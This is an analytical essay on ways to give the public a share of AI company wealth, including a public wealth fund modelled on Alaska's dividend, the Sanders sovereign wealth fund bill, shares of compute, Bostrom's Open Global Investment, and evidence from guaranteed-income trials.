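A public wealth fund owns shares or other assets for the public and can pay out part of what they earn. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that other leading laboratories do the same, in a fund modelled on Alaska's. None of those laboratories had indicated that it would join when Tom's Hardware covered the talks in July. OpenAI was then worth $852 billion, so 5% would be about $43 billion, or $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year.

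Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, is much larger. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. This is correct at June 2026 valuations. But if the shares neither rose in value nor paid dividends, the fund would have to sell some every year to make these payments, and would lose half its holdings in about 14 years.

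The bill would also give the public an indirect say in AI companies' decisions. A commission of seven would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Voters would gain a way to correct an AI company, but seven people would control half the stock of every large AI company in the country. Rivals that share their biggest owner have less reason to compete, and a president with a compliant Congress could eventually fill the commission with allies.

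Even a small stake gives a regulator a reason to be lenient with the companies. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. If a safety rule lowered AI companies' combined value by $100 billion, a government that owned 5% of them would lose $5 billion, and one that owned half would lose $50 billion. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. Separating the fund from the regulator would help, although both would still answer to politicians who wanted the dividend to grow.

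Supporters can point to the government's 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400% in under a year. But one good investment during a boom in chip stocks is weak evidence that the next will do well. The Intel deal also relied on an existing law, while a deal with the AI laboratories would probably need a new act of Congress.

### A share of the computing power

In 2024, Altman suggested that everyone might one day receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. Chip firms had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. If Americans shared a fifth of these equally, there would be one chip for every 85 people. Each person would get about 100 hours a year, worth about $200 at a rent of $2 an hour. If everyone on Earth shared the same chips, each person would get about four hours a year, worth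 less than $10.

Selling those hours only gives a person a small income, but pooling them could make society more resilient. A city of a million Americans would have almost 12,000 chips, enough to run about 900 copies of an open model with a trillion parameters. A city government, union or university could use them to check what companies and officials were doing. But the chips would have to be in data centres that the companies under scrutiny didn't own, because whoever runs the machines can switch them off.

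### Open Global Investment

Bostrom proposes letting private companies develop AGI and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate safety, but would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. Bostrom thinks foreign owners would have less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them. He considers the present situation a rough version of this model, and says he doesn't put the proposal forward with "a very high level of conviction" (Bostrom's preface).

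He argues that this would be more equal than an American government project. He roughly estimates that the world's share ownership has a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of 0.90 to 0.92. If a project belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, for a Gini of about 0.96. But someone in a poor country who owns no shares would get nothing directly from either arrangement.

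Votes could be far more concentrated than income. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Ordinary shareholders would then be in much the same position as the well-paid residents with the poisoned water. The promise against punitive taxes protects small shareholders, but it also makes it harder for a legislature to help people who have no shares.

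| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | A body nobody has designed yet | Moving profit to a firm that didn't sign |
| Taxes on profit, capital gains or tokens | Companies, investors or customers | The legislature | A later legislature, or companies moving abroad |
| Cash income | Taxpayers or a public fund | The legislature | Budget cuts |
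| Public wealth fund | The companies' existing shareholders | The fund's managers and the legislature | Selling the shares or spending the income elsewhere |
| Shares of compute | Data-centre owners or taxpayers | Each recipient, within the host's rules | The host switching off the service |
| Open Global Investment | People who buy shares | Mostly holders of high-vote shares | A government that breaks its promises |
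| Founders' pledges | Founders | Founders | Founders changing their minds |

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. The fund is worth $83 billion, or about $110,000 per resident. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the smallest ever when adjusted for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The governor had proposed about $3,900. The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 of energy relief that the state could afford because the Iran war had raised oil prices (Juneau Independent, 2026).

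The fund stayed large while the dividend shrank because Alaska's constitution prevents politicians from spending the fund's principal. Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains that no such rule protects the dividend, which the legislature has set in budget negotiations since 2017. The dividend therefore competes with all other state spending. Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the fund already pays for 50 to 60% of state operations. Cutting the dividend to keep schools open may have been sensible, but it shows how easily a payment can shrink even when the recipients own the asset behind it.

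Elections seem to give Alaska's dividend some protection. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. If Alaskans couldn't vote out their lawmakers, the dividend might well be even smaller.

Alaska's dividend doesn't appear to have stopped people working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), found no effect on overall employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. The payment is too small to show what would happen if people could live on it.

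### What cash trials have found

An American trial paid $12,000 a year, slightly more than the largest dividend in the table of profits. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. They randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised recipients' household income by about 40%. OpenAI funded $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, and research grants paid for the analysis (University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*).

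Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. The share of recipients in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure and didn't find better jobs. Their reported well-being rose in the first year, then fell back to the control group's level. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found similarly short-lived improvements in stress and food security.

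Other trials paid participants less, and most found smaller effects on work. Vivalt and colleagues summarise the American trials, and *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the Kenyan results.

| Trial | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 1 to 2 fewer hours a week |
| Compton, California | About $450 a month | 2 years | Moderate fall in other income |
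| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $400 a month | 10 months | No significant effect |
| Baby's First Years, four US cities | $333 a month | 6 years | None found among mothers |
| Villages in Kenya | About $23 a month per adult | 12 years planned | No overall fall after two years, more self-employment |

A trial in Stockton, California, paid $500 a month for two years, but it had only 131 recipients and the pandemic began halfway through (*Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, 2023). Together, the trials give fairly good evidence that modest, temporary payments don't make most people stop working. They are weaker evidence about permanent payments, because someone who knows the money will end in three years has good reason to keep a job.

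The money also had little effect on politics. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, which covers the Texas and Illinois trial, found no effect on political participation and little change in recipients' policy preferences. As an exception, OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients became more favourable towards their state's governor, although the money came from non-profits. If people credit whoever is in charge for their comfort, AI owners who pay well might face less opposition than they deserve. The evidence for this is weak, since recipients didn't vote differently.

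Household trials can't show how such payments would affect political power. A trial measures the difference between people who get the money and people who don't, so it can't detect anything that affects both groups equally. Both groups in Texas and Illinois lived under governments that needed their taxes and among employers who needed workers, and a thousand recipients were too few to change that. The money also came from charities that had made a fixed commitment and didn't seek to govern, so the trial didn't test how people behave towards a payer who could cut them off for protesting.

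### Capital flight and weaker incentives

Critics of the Sanders bill expect it to drive AI companies abroad and put American ones at a disadvantage (Columbia Gorge News). Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries behind most sovereign wealth funds. Oil stays in the ground, whereas engineers can leave and a leading AI company can become worthless in ten years. A one-time tax on existing stock is harder to avoid, because a company that moves afterwards doesn't get its shares back, but founders could still start the next company somewhere else.

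Governments can reduce this problem by acting together or taxing sales to local customers. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals, although the United States later won an exemption for its own companies. Cooperation is therefore possible, but the country with the most valuable companies has the strongest reason to opt out.

The effect on incentives depends on what investors expect governments to do next. If they think there is a 30% chance that a government will take half of any successful company, success is worth 15% less to them, even if the government never does it. A tax with published rates would do less damage than repeated "one-time" levies. Somewhat weaker incentives might also have a benefit, since in several models of the AI race, companies move faster than is good even for them. The benefit would be smaller if foreign rivals didn't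 slow down too.

### Poorer countries

Most American proposals would pay only Americans. Sanders justifies the public's claim by saying that companies built AI on the "collective knowledge of humanity", but people all over the world wrote the books and websites that models were trained on. A country whose call centres and software firms lose their customers to AI may also have no AI company of its own to tax.

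Buying shares on the open market is a poor solution for such a country. If investors pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, a yearly income of $24 per person costs $600 per person, about a quarter of Kenya's yearly output per head. Rich countries could buy the shares for poorer ones. Companies could also pay into an international fund, which O'Keefe and colleagues see as a major advantage of the Windfall Clause over most taxes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI’s Role in Reshaping Power Distribution* describes a proposed Windfall Trust that would build a global safety net.

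Even a small part of a national fund could do a lot of good abroad. If yearly profit were $20 trillion, giving away a tenth of the American fund would lower each American's payment from $11,800 to about $10,600 and provide $500 a year for each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day. American voters would have to agree to this, and the recipients couldn't vote against a government that later stopped paying.

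### Payments afterwards or ownership beforehand

Owners of AI who no longer need the public's work have less reason to keep a promise to support the public. This is the most serious objection to relying on payments that start after AI has replaced most workers. Legislators can direct such payments to the people who lose most, and they can wait to raise the money until they know how large the problem is. But the public's bargaining power would be weakest by the time legislators needed the most money from owners.

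Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* partly illustrates the problem. Its economic framework recommends different policies for unemployment of 5%, 10% and unprecedented levels. At 5%, it would let more people hold investment accounts set up in advance and allow those accounts, which can now hold only index funds, to own stakes in AI companies. It recommends basic income, sovereign wealth models and new taxes to replace lost incomes mainly for unprecedented unemployment. Waiting until then avoids paying for a disaster that may never happen, but a legislature might by that point find it much harder to pass those taxes over the companies' objections. Anthropic has also committed $350 million, about $1 per American, to research and fellowships.

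Shares in AI companies that people receive in advance pay out automatically if profits grow, which is when wages are most likely to have fallen. Courts and a long tradition of property law also protect shareholders. But people can lose their stake without anyone breaking the law. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and a small group ended up owning much of the country's industry. A company can also shrink the public's stake by issuing new shares. If it increases the number of shares by 25% three times and the public gets none of the new ones, a 20% stake falls to about 10%.

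Citizens can't sell their stakes in a public fund like Alaska's, and a right to buy part of every new share issue would keep the fund's holdings from being diluted. The fund would also need to own shares in companies other than AI developers, because the profit may go to chip makers or to companies that use AI well. If the law set the dividend by a formula, politicians couldn't quietly cut it each year. If citizens could elect or remove the fund's managers, the fund's shareholder votes would give them some control over the companies. Such a fund would make it considerably harder to abandon the public. But it would still depend on courts that enforce the public's ownership and on police who obey the courts, so it can't protect people from a group that has already taken control of both.
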